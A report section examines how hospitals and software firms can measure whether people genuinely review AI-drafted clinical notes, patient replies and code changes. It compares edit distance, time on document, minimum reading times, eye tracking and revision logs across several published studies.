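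*MindCopilot* (2026), a paper on people writing with language models, gives examples of these measures going wrong. One involves compression distance, which reflects how much of one text a program could build by copying stretches of the other. Two sentences about a research method had a tiny compression distance because their structure and vocabulary were nearly the same, even though the method in one of them was wrong. BLEU and ROUGE similarly failed to reflect the error in a sentence that overstated a scientific finding, because it reused most of the words of the accurate one.

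### Five changes to a 300-word note

The table compares the failures using five possible changes to the same 300-word note, with edits counted by word.

| Change | Edits | Divided by final length | Divided by longer text | Translation edit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "5 mg" becomes "50 mg" | 1 | 0.33% | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| "sore knee" becomes "sore left knee" | 1 | 0.33% | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| Add "He gets short of breath when climbing the stairs" | 9 | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
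| Move a 60-word paragraph | 120 | 40% | 40% | 0.33% |
| Cut the note to 120 words | 180 | 150% | 60% | 150% |

The first change corrects a tenfold dosing error, but every measure gives it the same value as the word "left". Moving the paragraph changes no fact about the patient, yet it scores 40% if she moves it past at least 60 other words. The translation edit rate corrects the high score for moved text, but it still gives the dosing correction the same value as the word "left".

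The edit needed in a real case can be just as short. At a National Academies workshop in April 2026, Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco, said that she and a patient had decided to stop tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, because of serious side effects. The scribe's note had "Continue tacrolimus", which she could have corrected by changing one word.

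Such corrections barely change the average edit distance. The Harbour clinic from the previous section signs 2,000 notes a month, and 400 of the drafts contain an error. Suppose each error needs one word changed. Physicians who caught every error would change 400 of the 600,000 words, or 0.07%. Harbour's physicians catch a quarter of the errors and change 100 words, or 0.02%. Any ordinary amount of rewording would hide this difference, even though Harbour's physicians miss 300 errors a month.

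### The UC Davis pilot

Thirty-one physicians volunteered for the pilot at UC Davis in July and August 2024 and used the scribe for 7,545 notes. Because of technical problems, the vendor could supply the percentage of words changed for only 960 of them. The median was 9.0%, and half of the notes fell between 2.5% and 21.9%. Physicians left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited.

The physicians also rated 356 of their drafts, usually on the day of the visit. They looked for omissions, invented statements, wrongly included material, and bias, and scored the severity of each from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if left uncorrected. About two thirds of the drafts had no reported problem. Nineteen (5.3%) contained an error with a severity of 4 or 5. Examples include an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain that was never part of the plan, an improper medication dose, and a false statement that the patient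 should continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug. A reviewer could fix any of these by changing a few words.

The study doesn't compare ratings with edits note by note, so it can't show whether any of the 143 unedited notes contained an error. About eight of them would have had a serious error if such errors were as common there as in the rated drafts, and none would if the physicians edited every draft that had one. The limit on acceptance from the previous section doesn't settle the question either. With problems in roughly a third of drafts, physicians could leave up to two thirds unchanged without letting an error through, and they left far fewer. The UC Davis team writes that it is now looking into how the vendor's figures correlate with physicians' ratings. A hospital would need that comparison before it could treat unedited notes as a warning sign.

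One pattern in the results suggests that heavy editing is a poor guide to errors. The ear, nose and throat specialists gave a perfect score to all 26 drafts they rated, but the median change in their 21 notes with editing data was 34.4% of words. Family physicians and internists, some of whose drafts got the lowest scores in the pilot, had medians of 8.3% and 9.5%. The samples are small and may not cover the same notes. Still, a specialist who changes a third of the words in a draft she considers free of errors is presumably rewriting it to suit her preferences.

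Individual physicians varied even more, with averages from 1.9% to 69.3%. A physician at the bottom of that range may trust the scribe too much, see patients with simple complaints that it handles well, or not mind its style.

How much people edit can also depend on what they believe about the text. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment, with financial incentives, in which researchers edited human- and AI-written scientific abstracts and other researchers decided whether to accept them. When editors weren't told where an abstract came from, they changed the human-written ones more, often because they found the AI-written ones easier to read. When editors knew the source, the amount of editing converged. In one example, the edit distance for a human-written abstract on 3D modelling was 300 for an editor who didn't know its source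 and 100 for one who did. The reviewers' decisions did not depend on whether a person or an AI system had written the original. Hazra and colleagues conclude that beliefs about AI authorship drove much of the editing, more than the quality of the text did. The participants were paid volunteers working on abstracts, so the size of the effect may not carry over to medicine, but two physicians who feel differently about their clinic's AI scribe will probably edit the same draft differently.

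### What clinicians at UC Irvine changed, and why

The University of California, Irvine, has kept both its AI scribes' drafts and the final notes, and a group of researchers there has studied the differences in several ways. The largest of these studies, *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026), compared 71,173 draft sections, such as the patient's history or the treatment plan, with the versions that 241 clinicians signed.

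To study how everyday language becomes medical language, Cho and colleagues built a dictionary of 71,386 pairs, such as "brittle bones" and "osteoporosis", and counted both kinds of term in the drafts and final sections, rather than measuring edit distance. The final sections contained 28.1% fewer everyday terms and 29.1% fewer clinical terms than the drafts. Since both kinds fell by about the same share, clinicians were probably cutting text much more than translating it. They directly swapped only about 1.2% of the everyday terms they removed for the clinical equivalents.

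They then used an algorithm to sort the 207 clinicians with more than ten sections each into three profiles, based on the average change in everyday terms and the share of sections with no change. Most clinicians (175) were moderate editors, with no change in 5.5% of their sections. Another 28 were heavy editors, whose sections lost about 133 everyday terms on average. The remaining four had no change in any section.

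Those four may be signing without reading, but the profiles can't establish that because they count only medical and lay terms. A clinician can edit a great deal without affecting either count, for example by correcting "10 mg" to "20 mg" or replacing one everyday term with another. Still, the four are so far from their colleagues that it would be sensible to compare a few of their signed notes with the drafts.

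For *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, the Irvine group also interviewed 30 clinicians about why they edit. Seventeen mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record. Twenty-five mentioned the precision their specialty requires, and 25 billing, legal or evidentiary standards. Twenty-six wanted notes that look professional and are quick to review.

Some edits corrected alarming errors, such as a draft that attributed a spouse's transplant to the patient, but many others changed statements that weren't false. A spine surgeon must make sure the note records a certain number of weeks of physical therapy, because the insurer won't approve an operation otherwise. An oncologist lists every detail of a consent discussion "just to be able to bill". One clinician had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", as legal protection in case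 the diagnosis turned out differently. A draft that mentions "black stool" becomes a note in which the patient "denies melena", the medical word for black stool.

The billing edits are the biggest problem with treating edit distance as a sign of careful review, because a physician can add the required sentences out of habit, at the same place in every note, without reading the rest of the draft.

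In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) sorted clinicians' edits to 200 notes by subject. They used a word-level Myers comparison to find 1,804 changes, which they grouped into 713 passages. Eight coders labelled each passage. Forty per cent of the passages involved procedures, tests or lab orders, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medications and 25.9% diagnoses. Fewer involved changes of terminology (11.6%) or of tone or certainty (7.2%).

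Most edits seem to concern the patient's care and few concern style, but this supports edit distance less than it appears to, because the labels record what a passage is about and not whether the draft had it wrong. Changing "cramping" to "cramping at night" counts as a symptom edit, and so does deleting a sentence about a symptom because the note is too long. The result also seems to contradict the interviews, but the interview figures are numbers of people and the coding figures are shares of passages. Guo and colleagues did find real mistakes among the medication edits. For example, one draft prescribed "one pump" of Keppra, an epilepsy drug, which the clinician changed to 500 mg. The coders' agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.568, where 0 is the level of chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so even with both texts in front of them they often disagreed about what an edit was about.

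Small edits can greatly change meaning, most clearly when they change how certain a statement is. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for such edits in 62,811 pairs of sections. The most common swap of one hedging term for another was "likely" to "possibly". Among the 6,568 sections where clinicians replaced text involving such terms, 3,440 became less certain and 2,516 more certain. A clinician who changes this one word to tone down a diagnosis has at least read the sentence and disagreed with how strongly it was put.

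The method of Zhou and colleagues also shows how easily a program can miss small edits. When lining up the two versions, it treated two sentences as identical if their similarity was at least 97 out of 100. That threshold is reasonable for skipping trivial differences, but it can also hide important ones. In the 61-character sentence "Continue lisinopril 10 mg once daily for high blood pressure.", changing the dose to 20 mg changes only one character. If the program measures similarity by characters, as such programs commonly do, the two sentences score about 98 and the dose correction is not counted as an edit.

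### Words that the draft left out

Clinicians at St Vincent's Hospital in Melbourne lengthened the drafts, the opposite of the pattern at Irvine. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* followed 248 patient visits in June and July 2025. The median draft had 168 words. Clinicians added a median of 50 words per note and deleted a median of zero. In total, they added 18,140 words and deleted 2,274.

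The research team then used a language model to help check whether each added passage was already in the transcript of the consultation. Of 872 additions, 722 (83%) were, so the speech recognition had picked up the information but the draft had left it out. In the section that gives the clinician's impression of the case, the share was over 95%. Some of this material may have been left out to condense the note, but the clinicians evidently wanted it back.

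The word counts need some caution because they don't add up. If clinicians had added 18,140 words to drafts totalling 44,589 and deleted 2,274, the final notes would contain 60,455 words, but the reported total is 54,140. The comparison either counted some unchanged text as new or missed thousands of deleted words. The researchers say their automated method may be slightly inaccurate. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the scribe.

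Other studies also found frequent omissions. They were the most common problem in the UC Davis ratings, affecting 18% of drafts. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of scribe technology, cites a comparison of several products in which, on average, 26.3% of the key clinical elements were missing or wrong.

A missing symptom affects edit distance very differently from a wrong dose. If the physician remembers the symptom, she has to write at least a phrase, so the correction shows up clearly. Adding 50 words to a 168-word draft is a 23% change on the UC Davis formula. If she doesn't remember it, the distance is zero. In *AI in Clinical Practice*, a talk at the same workshop as Yazdany's, Lee gave the example of a physician who, between patients, takes five seconds to sign a note that is missing a symptom.

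A clinic's average edit distance depends heavily on how many details its AI scribe omits and how many of those the physicians remember. If the scribe leaves out a lot, attentive physicians will look like heavy editors.

### Sorting the edits by what they change

One way to avoid counting all words the same is to weight the edits. *MindCopilot* proposes a measure called KED, which breaks a revision into parts and weights each by how complex the changed item is, how it relates to other things in the sentence, and what role it plays there. A corrected drug name would then count for more than a corrected preposition. This is closer to what translators would call cognitive effort. But somebody has to judge what the weights should be, and a clinic would want them to reflect the danger to the patient as well as the editor's effort.

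The other approach is to classify edits instead of weighting them. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Actionable Feedback* to train better scribes. They used data from 30,000 visits, in more than 50 specialties, from a commercial scribe product. Several of them work, or were interns, at Abridge, which makes scribes. They first split every revision into "atomic edits", the smallest changes that come from a single intention. If a physician changes a dose and also turns a paragraph into bullet points, those are two edits, even if they touch the same line.

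They then classify each edit by whether it changes the clinical content or only the format and style, and by whether most clinicians would want it or it is one person's preference. They call a clinical edit "grounded" if the AI system's inputs support it, for example when the transcript has the right dose and the draft doesn't. An edit is "ungrounded" if it adds information the system could not have had, such as a lab result that arrived later.

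Jeong and colleagues estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes had at least one ungrounded edit. This affects how to interpret edit distance, because a physician who adds a lab result improves the note without correcting a mistake in the draft, and the addition doesn't show whether she read the rest of it.

They also tested the effect of ignoring the distinction. Because clinics don't publish their edits, they simulated edits to hospital summaries and trained three small language models on them. Models trained on all the edits wrote summaries closer to what clinicians had written, but with more statements that the patient's records didn't support. When the researchers removed the ungrounded edits before training, most of the improvement remained and the unsupported statements largely disappeared.

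The classification relies on a language model whose accuracy is moderate. On hospital summaries, it agreed with nurse practitioners on whether an edit was clinical in 18 of 24 cases (75%). On grounded versus ungrounded, it matched clinicians' judgements in 78% of cases for one of the three models' drafts. On whether an edit was a general improvement or a personal preference, agreement was 52%, hardly better than chance, though the experts themselves were unanimous on only 64% of those edits.

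In the previous section's model, reviewers correct errors in a share *c* × *e* × *d* of all drafts. Neither the acceptance rate nor the edit distance gives this share, because reviewers also edit for style. If a program could pick out the notes with a genuine correction, a clinic could measure the share directly. With the draft error rate *e* from another source, it could then calculate *c* × *d*, the share of errors that its physicians catch. For Harbour the result would be 25%, which is correct.

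A program that is right three times out of four would give an answer that is off by a good deal. Suppose Harbour's physicians also reword a fifth of their 1,600 sound drafts, which makes 320 notes with only style edits. The program would wrongly label 80 of these as corrections and correctly label 75 of the 100 real ones. The clinic would count 155 corrections and conclude that its physicians catch 39% of errors.

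## Time on document: how long the reviewer had it open

Dr Adams signs half of her notes without reading them, and Dr Baker reads all of his but misses half of the errors. They can have the same acceptance rate and much the same edit distance, but their times should differ because Adams can sign an unread note seconds after opening it, while Baker needs a minute or more for each one. A very short time on document shows that the reviewer can't have read the whole draft, but a long time is much weaker evidence of how closely they checked it.

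### From log entries to a duration

Suppose a physician opens a 300-word draft at 14:00 and signs it at 14:06. The log records six events in between, mostly scrolling, which divide the six minutes into gaps of 10, 40, 10, 20, 240, 15 and 25 seconds.

The physician's time on document is six minutes. To get her active time, the analyst chooses an inactivity cut-off, the longest pause that still counts as work. He then either drops longer pauses entirely or counts them up to the cut-off, assuming she kept reading for a while before she turned away.

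| Inactivity cut-off | Active time if longer gaps count as zero | Active time if longer gaps count up to the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0 seconds | 35 seconds |
| 30 seconds | 80 seconds | 140 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 120 seconds | 180 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 360 seconds | 360 seconds |

The same session can therefore have an active time of anything from zero to six minutes. The 40-second gap is probably reading, since at 240 words a minute the physician could read about half the note in that time. During the 240-second gap, the physician could have been on the phone or checking the dose against the patient's prescriptions in another system, and the log would look the same in both cases.

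Cut-offs work better for typing, which produces events constantly, than for reading, which often produces none. A physician may read a 300-word note that fits on one screen for 75 seconds without touching the mouse, then sign it. A 60-second cut-off that drops longer gaps would record her active time as zero. A colleague who scrolls idly during a phone call would get credit for the whole call. To measure review, the cut-off should be at least as long as it takes to read a full screen of text.

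Time on document overstates review when several notes are open at once. If a physician has three notes open in tabs for ten minutes, subtracting opening times from approval times gives 30 minutes of review. Counting only the window in front solves this, but it undercounts review by a physician who checks the draft against the transcript, because her minutes in the transcript no longer count towards the note. An organisation that wants to measure checking should add those minutes back.

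The analyst also needs a rule for drafts that the reviewer opens more than once. A physician might read a note at noon, close it while waiting for a lab result, and sign it at five after a glance. Timing only the last opening would make that look like a hasty approval.

### Checking the clock against observation

*What's DAT?* (Beller, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta measures Diff Authoring Time, the active time that goes into each code change, or "diff". The operating system reports which program is in front and whether anyone is using it. Each time a developer saves a step of work to the shared code history, the software assigns the preceding editing session to that step, and so to a diff. It doesn't count periods of inactivity.

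Each minute counts towards at most one diff, so if a developer's diffs add up to more time than she spent in her coding tools that day, the program has counted some minutes twice.

To test the measure, a researcher watched screen recordings of more than a dozen developers at work and noted what they did and when. Beller and colleagues report an average accuracy of over 90%, with computed times on average within 5% of the observed times. They also asked developers, just after a diff shipped, how long they had spent on it. The answers for 968 diffs generally agreed with the computed times but were slightly longer. For an earlier version of the measure, the difference grew with the length of the work.

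This is good evidence of what Rule and colleagues call criterion validity, because the logged time agrees with an observer's. But the developers in the recordings were producing diffs, so they were typing much of the time. A hospital that wants to time physicians reading drafts would have to repeat the validation with physicians doing that task. Beller and colleagues intend their measure for judging tools and workflows, not the people who use them.

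### Nine hundred replies in Groningen

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) used audit logs from the university hospital in Groningen to time 919 replies that 100 clinicians in 14 specialties sent to patients between March and June 2024. The record system showed each patient's message beside a draft by GPT-4, and the clinician could start from the draft or from a blank reply. Clinicians had to open the draft before they could send it.

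The researchers measured three intervals. Read-to-action time runs from when the clinician last opens the message to when she starts a reply. Drafting time runs from there until she sends it, and total time covers both. To remove interruptions, they excluded messages with a read-to-action time over ten minutes or a drafting time over six minutes. Each rule removed 4% of the messages.

They also grouped the replies that began from a draft by how much of the draft's wording the clinician kept, because some clinicians had opened the draft and then deleted nearly all of it. The table gives median times in seconds.

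| How the clinician replied | Replies | Read-to-action | Drafting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank reply | 390 | 34 | 88 | 157 |
| Started from the draft, kept under 10% | 302 | 54 | 100 | 171 |
| Started from the draft, kept 10% or more | 227 | 53 | 74 | 153 |

Clinicians who kept a good part of the draft spent 19 seconds longer reading and 14 seconds less writing than those who started from scratch. Their median total time was 153 seconds, against 157 for those who started from scratch. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would still appear in 69% of samples (p = 0.69). The median reading and writing times don't add up to the median total because the median of a sum is generally not the sum of the medians.

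The extra 19 seconds would be enough to read the draft, since the median draft had 53 words, which take about 13 seconds at 240 words a minute. But it is doubtful that clinicians read the whole draft before they began, because read-to-action time was almost the same for the shortest replies (56 seconds, with a median draft of 34 words) and the longest (55 seconds, with a median draft of 100 words). If everyone had read to the end first, the longer drafts should have taken about 16 seconds more. Drafting time rose from 43 to 145 seconds between the same groups, so clinicians probably did some of their reading after they had clicked to start. The groups are small, with 53 and 57 replies, and the times within them vary widely.

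Longer reading also doesn't mean the draft made clinicians work more carefully. Clinicians chose how to reply, and someone who sees at once what to answer may start typing and ignore the draft. The study measured use, rewording and time, so it can't show whether clinicians caught any errors in the extra seconds.

The exclusions hardly affect these results, because dropping the slowest 4% of messages only moves the median to what used to be the 48th percentile. They would matter a lot for an average. If 96 of 100 messages take a minute and four stay open for an hour, the average is over three minutes with those four and one minute without them. The rule also has a drawback, since if a clinician spent eleven minutes looking up a patient's results before replying, that message would be excluded as an interruption.

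### Time spent waiting

The Groningen clock starts when a message is last opened, so it leaves out any hours the message spent in the inbox before then. Many published review times include that wait.

Kudrjavets and Rastogi (2023), in *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?*, collected the definitions that software companies and researchers use. Time-to-merge runs from the publication of a change until it joins the main code. Google focuses on how quickly a reviewer first responds, and some researchers use "review time" for the time from publication to acceptance. The 75 practitioners they surveyed, most of them experienced, ranked time-to-merge as the most useful of these figures to improve. Review time includes waiting, so a change that waits 23 hours and is then read for one minute has a review time of just over 23 hours.

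Elapsed time still gives an upper limit on review time. Half of the coding agents' performance changes described earlier were merged into the main code within about two minutes of submission, so nobody can have spent longer than that reviewing them before the merge.

*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) compared clinicians' notes written with an AI scribe with notes written the usual way in a network of 14 emergency departments in Virginia. After the scribe's general release, clinicians completed scribe notes an average of 21.3 hours after deciding whether to admit or discharge the patient, compared with 24.9 hours for other notes. Their active editing time was about 19 minutes per note.

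Every clinician who used the scribe also wrote some notes without it, so Kashiouris and colleagues could compare editing time within each of 164 clinicians, which removes the effect of habitual speed. The median was 19.2 minutes with the scribe and 18.4 without. The median difference within the same clinician was 0.17 minutes, or ten seconds, with a 95% confidence interval from one minute less to about a minute and a half more (p = 0.349). An unpaired comparison of all notes suggested a saving of 22 seconds, which disappeared in the paired comparison.

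Clinicians typed 722 fewer characters in a scribe note but showed no saving in editing time. The data can't show whether they used the time they saved on typing to read the draft, because they chose which visits to record and the typical user had the scribe write only 16% of her notes. The confidence interval also includes a difference of 93 seconds, which is longer than it takes to read a 300-word note.

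The definition of editing time is an even bigger problem for anyone studying review. Timing starts with the first keystroke or cursor placement after the draft exists, stops when the clinician signs, and leaves out any stretch of more than 60 seconds without keyboard or mouse activity. If a clinician reads the whole draft before touching it, that reading may therefore not be counted. Kashiouris and colleagues also discarded notes that contained text but had an editing time of zero, because they considered that implausible. A physician who signs a draft without touching it could leave exactly that record. These choices are sensible in a study of documentation workload, but they could remove the notes most useful to someone looking for unread approvals.

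### The reading floor

The reading floor is the shortest time in which a person could plausibly read a whole text. It is the word count divided by a reading speed. At 240 words a minute, a common round figure for adults reading silently, a 300-word note takes 75 seconds.

| Time from opening to approval | Speed needed to read all 300 words | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds | 1,500 words a minute | Not read in full |
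| 45 seconds | 400 words a minute | Read in full only by a fast reader |
| 75 seconds | 240 words a minute | Full reading possible |
| 90 seconds | 200 words a minute | Full reading possible |
| 10 minutes | 30 words a minute | Full reading possible |

The physician who signed the wrong lisinopril dose had her note open for 45 seconds. A fast reader could have finished it in that time, so the minimum reading time doesn't show whether she read it all. Approval after 12 seconds would rule out a full reading, but even 90 seconds wouldn't confirm one, since she could have been talking to a colleague with the note on her screen.

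The floor works only if the time compared with it is never shorter than the reviewer's actual reading time. Active time can be shorter, as with the physician who reads for 75 seconds without touching the mouse. The analyst should therefore add up the whole time the draft was open, across every opening, and include time spent anywhere else the reviewer could have read the text, such as a preview on her phone.

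With those precautions, the floor sets an upper limit on coverage. Physicians at the Harbour clinic read 625 of their 2,000 notes a month and sign the other 1,375 unread. Suppose 900 of the unread notes are open for less than the floor, while phone calls and forgotten windows keep the other 475 open for longer. From those 900 approvals, the clinic can conclude that its coverage is at most 55%.

A floor on reading time gives a low but useful estimate of how many errors escape review. On the assumptions behind the acceptance formula, at least 45% of Harbour's 400 wrong drafts passed uncorrected, or 180 a month. The true number is 300, because the floor misses the 475 unread notes that stayed open and doesn't detect errors that physicians overlook while reading. For the same reason, Dr Baker, whose times never fall below the floor, looks like a model reviewer.

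Software companies have used a similar idea in code review. Since 2006, SmartBear, which sells code review tools, has flagged reviews that were too quick for the size of the change, according to *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023), a paper from Meta.

### The physician who was in the room

A physician might object that she doesn't need 75 seconds. She examined the patient an hour ago, knows what she decided, and can recognise a correct note much faster than a stranger could read it. A minimum time based on ordinary reading speed would then misclassify her as careless when she is only efficient.

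She is partly right, because her memory of the visit helps her notice what the scribe left out. A physician who remembers the patient's shortness of breath and spends 30 seconds looking for it in the note may do more good than one who reads every word but doesn't remember the visit.

Her memory doesn't help with everything, though. When she reads "continue lisinopril 10 mg" just after discussing lisinopril, she may see what she expects to see. Memory also fades. The draft in our example was ready at 10:42, and the physician opened it at 12:15, presumably after seeing other patients. In the Virginia emergency departments, clinicians finished their notes most of a day after deciding where the patient should go. The objection doesn't apply at all to a nurse who answers a message from a patient she has never met.

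Even where the objection holds, it is an argument for spot-checking. A physician may look only at the plan, because a mistake there would do the most harm. Her review adds nothing to coverage, but the clinic can still set a minimum time for the part it expects her to read. An 80-word plan takes 20 seconds to read, so an approval after 12 seconds is too fast even for the plan alone.

Floors should also differ between reviewers. Suppose Adams reads at 400 words a minute and Baker at 200, so that a 300-word note takes them 45 and 90 seconds. A common floor of 75 seconds would wrongly flag a note that Adams reads in 50 seconds and clear one that Baker signs after 80, before he could have finished. A clinic could time each physician reading a few notes in full and base her floor on the fastest reading. A fast floor misses some unread notes but rarely flags a physician who did read, which is the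 right way to err if her reading times might be used as evidence in a dispute.

The minimum reading time is only informative for long texts. For the 53-word replies in Groningen it is 13 seconds, and a nurse would need about that long just to read the patient's question. For a hospital-stay summary of 1,200 words it is five minutes, so an approval after 40 seconds is hard to explain. Template text that is the same in every note shouldn't count towards the length, since nobody needs to reread it. A single approval below the minimum may be an accident, such as a second click on a note the physician had read on paper. A clinic therefore needs the distribution of times over many notes, and how it changes over months, before it draws conclusions about anyone.

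### Eyeball Time

Meta has used reviewing time in experiments with thousands of developers. Every diff at the company needs a review, and Meta found that developers were less satisfied with the process the longer their slowest quarter of diffs took to review. It set out to reduce Time In Review, the total time a diff waits for a reviewer to act, across all rounds of revision.

Hurrying reviewers could lead them to approve code changes they had hardly looked at, which Meta calls rubber-stamping. The team therefore added Eyeball Time, the total time reviewers spend looking at a code change, as a guardrail metric, meaning one that must not get worse while another improves. They expected Eyeball Time to fall if rubber-stamping increased.

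Meta tested a tool called NudgeBot, which sends a chat message to a diff's most likely reviewers after 24 hours without any action. *Accelerating Code Reviews With Nudges*, DX's newsletter summary of Meta's paper, describes a 28-day trial with about 15,000 developers in the test group and 16,000 in the control group. The researchers randomised clusters of developers who often reviewed each other's work, so that nudges to one group would have less effect on the other. Time In Review fell by 6.8%, and the share of diffs that took more than three days to close fell by 11.9%. None of the guardrail metrics, including Eyeball Time, got significantly worse.

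Meta also ran three randomised experiments on how it recommends reviewers, described in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*. In one, a new recommender was faster and more accurate on 82,000 diffs. In another, an attempt to spread work away from the busiest reviewers had mixed results. The last assigned a named person to diffs that went to a whole team, where each member may assume that somebody else will review them, and this cut Time In Review by 11.6%. Time on the review page didn't change significantly in any of the three (p = 0.58, 0.85 and 0.37).

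Reviewing time is much better for comparing large random groups than for judging a single reviewer. Both groups have the same mix of diffs, fast readers and phone calls, so a difference between them probably comes from the tool. An organisation could run the same kind of trial to find out whether a new AI drafting tool makes its staff careless, as long as the drafts are equally good and equally long in both groups.

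Average review time can hide a fair amount of rubber-stamping, so finding no significant change in it is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose reviewers spend an average of two minutes on each of 100 diffs, and the tool leads them to approve ten of the quicker ones after five seconds instead of a minute. Total review time falls by 4.6%, from 12,000 seconds to 11,450. A trial would need to be precise to detect that, and a few diffs left open over lunch would cancel it out. The share of reviews shorter than a minimum reading time would rise by up to ten percentage points, which would be easier to detect.

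Another of Meta's features, Next Reviewable Diff, offers reviewers a new diff as soon as they finish one. Meta reports that it led to 17% more review actions a day. If reviewers spent the same total time, each action got about 15% less time. Meta doesn't give Eyeball Time for this feature, though the feature would be an obvious place to look for rubber-stamping.

Reviews can also improve without taking much longer, so measuring only time can miss the improvement. In the 2026 paper *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues tested an extra step for the 5% of diffs that a model rated most likely to cause a fault. The software assigned an additional expert reviewer and asked authors for a reason if they tried to go ahead without approval. Reviewers commented more, authors revised more, and the share of diffs whose final version was no longer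 high-risk rose by 9.56%, while reviewing time rose by only 0.45%. The experts may already have known where to look, and the software highlighted risky passages for them.

### Eye tracking

The software that measures Eyeball Time does not track anyone's eyes. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) used an eye tracker to record how 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations reviewed four short code files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the output of an invented AI tool and included the prompt. Some participants saw a passage with the label and others saw it without, so any difference in how they read it must come from the label or from chance.

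The researchers measured fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot for more than 200 milliseconds) and saccades (the jumps between them). Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading, and long ones suggest skimming.

Participants looked longer at code with the AI label. They spent an extra 15 seconds, or 60% more, on a 25-line passage, and five seconds more on a complex six-line passage that took about 15 seconds without the label. There was no meaningful difference for short, simple passages. Many participants said they had reviewed the AI-labeled code more thoroughly, but the length of their eye jumps stayed the same, at roughly 85 to 110 pixels. Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers took more time but were no more thorough.

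That conclusion depends on jump length being a good measure of thoroughness. A reviewer who looks longer at each line may be thinking harder about it, and Khojah and colleagues cite earlier research in which longer fixation on faulty code was associated with finding more bugs. They put faults into the files to make the task realistic but didn't score whether participants found them, so it's unclear whether the extra 15 seconds improved detection.

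Either way, the label's effect is a problem for anyone who relies on time on document. The code was identical, and the time changed because of what people believed about it. Similarly, editors in the experiment by Hazra and colleagues changed a text more or less depending on what they knew about its source. If a clinic adds an "AI-generated" banner to its drafts, review times may rise without physicians catching more errors.

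The study also suggests that a minimum reading time based on length works poorly for code. A five-line passage that followed the pattern of the functions around it took less time than a six-line passage with nested conditions. A minimum set in seconds per line would be too strict for the first or too lenient for the second.

Participants also differed in what they used the time for. Twelve of the 32 applied different criteria to the labelled code. Those who distrusted AI mostly checked its logic. A test manager with six years' experience trusted AI code more than human code and expected its faults to be in quality rather than logic. The manager still spent longer on the labelled passages, but mainly to look for poor style.

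## Revision logs: what the reviewer opened, changed and later corrected

A revision log is a time-stamped record of what a reviewer opened, changed, approved and later corrected. Two very different reviews can have the same acceptance rate, edit distance and time on document, but they can often be distinguished by the order of events in their logs.

### Two reviews of 90 seconds

Suppose our physician spends 90 seconds in each of two sessions on the 300-word note about the man with the sore knee. Her window shows about half of the note at a time, and the plan, which contains the wrong dose, is in the second half. In the checking session, she reads to the end, looks up the dose in the transcript and corrects it. In the idle session, she tidies the opening line and leaves the note on her screen.

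| Time | Checking session | Idle session |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Opens the draft | Opens the draft |
| 0:04 | | Starts editing the opening line |
| 0:10 | | "a very pleasant 61-year-old gentleman" is now "a 61-year-old man" |
| 0:25 | Scrolls to the second half | |
| 0:52 | Highlights "continue lisinopril 10 mg" and sees the transcript passage | |
| 1:04 | Starts editing the dose | |
| 1:10 | The line is now "increase lisinopril to 20 mg" | |
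| 1:30 | Approves | Approves |

Both notes count as edited, have an edit distance of three words, and were open for 90 seconds. Active time distinguishes the two sessions only if the inactivity cut-off is suitable. If the analyst drops gaps longer than 60 seconds, the idle session has 10 seconds of active time and the checking session has 90. With a five-minute cut-off, both have 90.

The log shows that the plan never appeared on the screen in the idle session, so the physician can't have read it there. In the checking session she reached the plan, opened the source of one line and began changing that line 12 seconds later. It is hard to see how she could have done this without checking the dose.

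### Scroll coverage

Scroll coverage is the share of the draft's words that appeared on the reviewer's screen before she approved it. It is about 50% for the idle session and 100% for the checking session. Like the reading floor, it can rule out a full reading but can't confirm one. In the 45-second review at the start of this report, the physician scrolled to the end of the note eight seconds after opening it, so her scroll coverage was 100%, but she signed it with the wrong dose.

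The measure improves if the software also records how long each part of the note was visible. A physician who spends 85 seconds on the history and three on the plan meets the 75-second minimum for the whole note, but not the 20-second minimum for the plan.

Scroll coverage is useless when the whole text fits on one screen, because it is always 100%. The software also has to record the window size, since the same scrolling reveals more text on a large monitor than on a phone.

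### Opening the evidence behind a sentence

Some AI drafts link their sentences to the source material. Abridge's *Verify a Note With Linked Evidence* explains that when a clinician highlights text in a note written by the company's scribe, the software highlights the matching passage of the transcript. Double-clicking that passage plays the audio. A log of these actions would record which statements the reviewer looked up.

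Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman tested a similar design for summaries of long medical records in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (2026). Forty-six clinicians and medical students read summaries of invented patients' records and could click any sentence to open the original note at the matching line. They could inspect as many sentences as they liked. They rated the tool highly and liked being able to check only the important or unexpected statements. The study doesn't report how many sentences people opened. Two of the three authors work for the company Abstractive Health.

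Counts of how often clinicians open the evidence behind an AI note are hard to find. In the survey *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, clinicians reported verifying 70% of AI-drafted content on average. Clinicians with more trust in the tools verified less, and those who had seen errors verified more. The survey doesn't show whether clinicians left the other 30% unverified out of good judgment about where errors occur or out of complacency.

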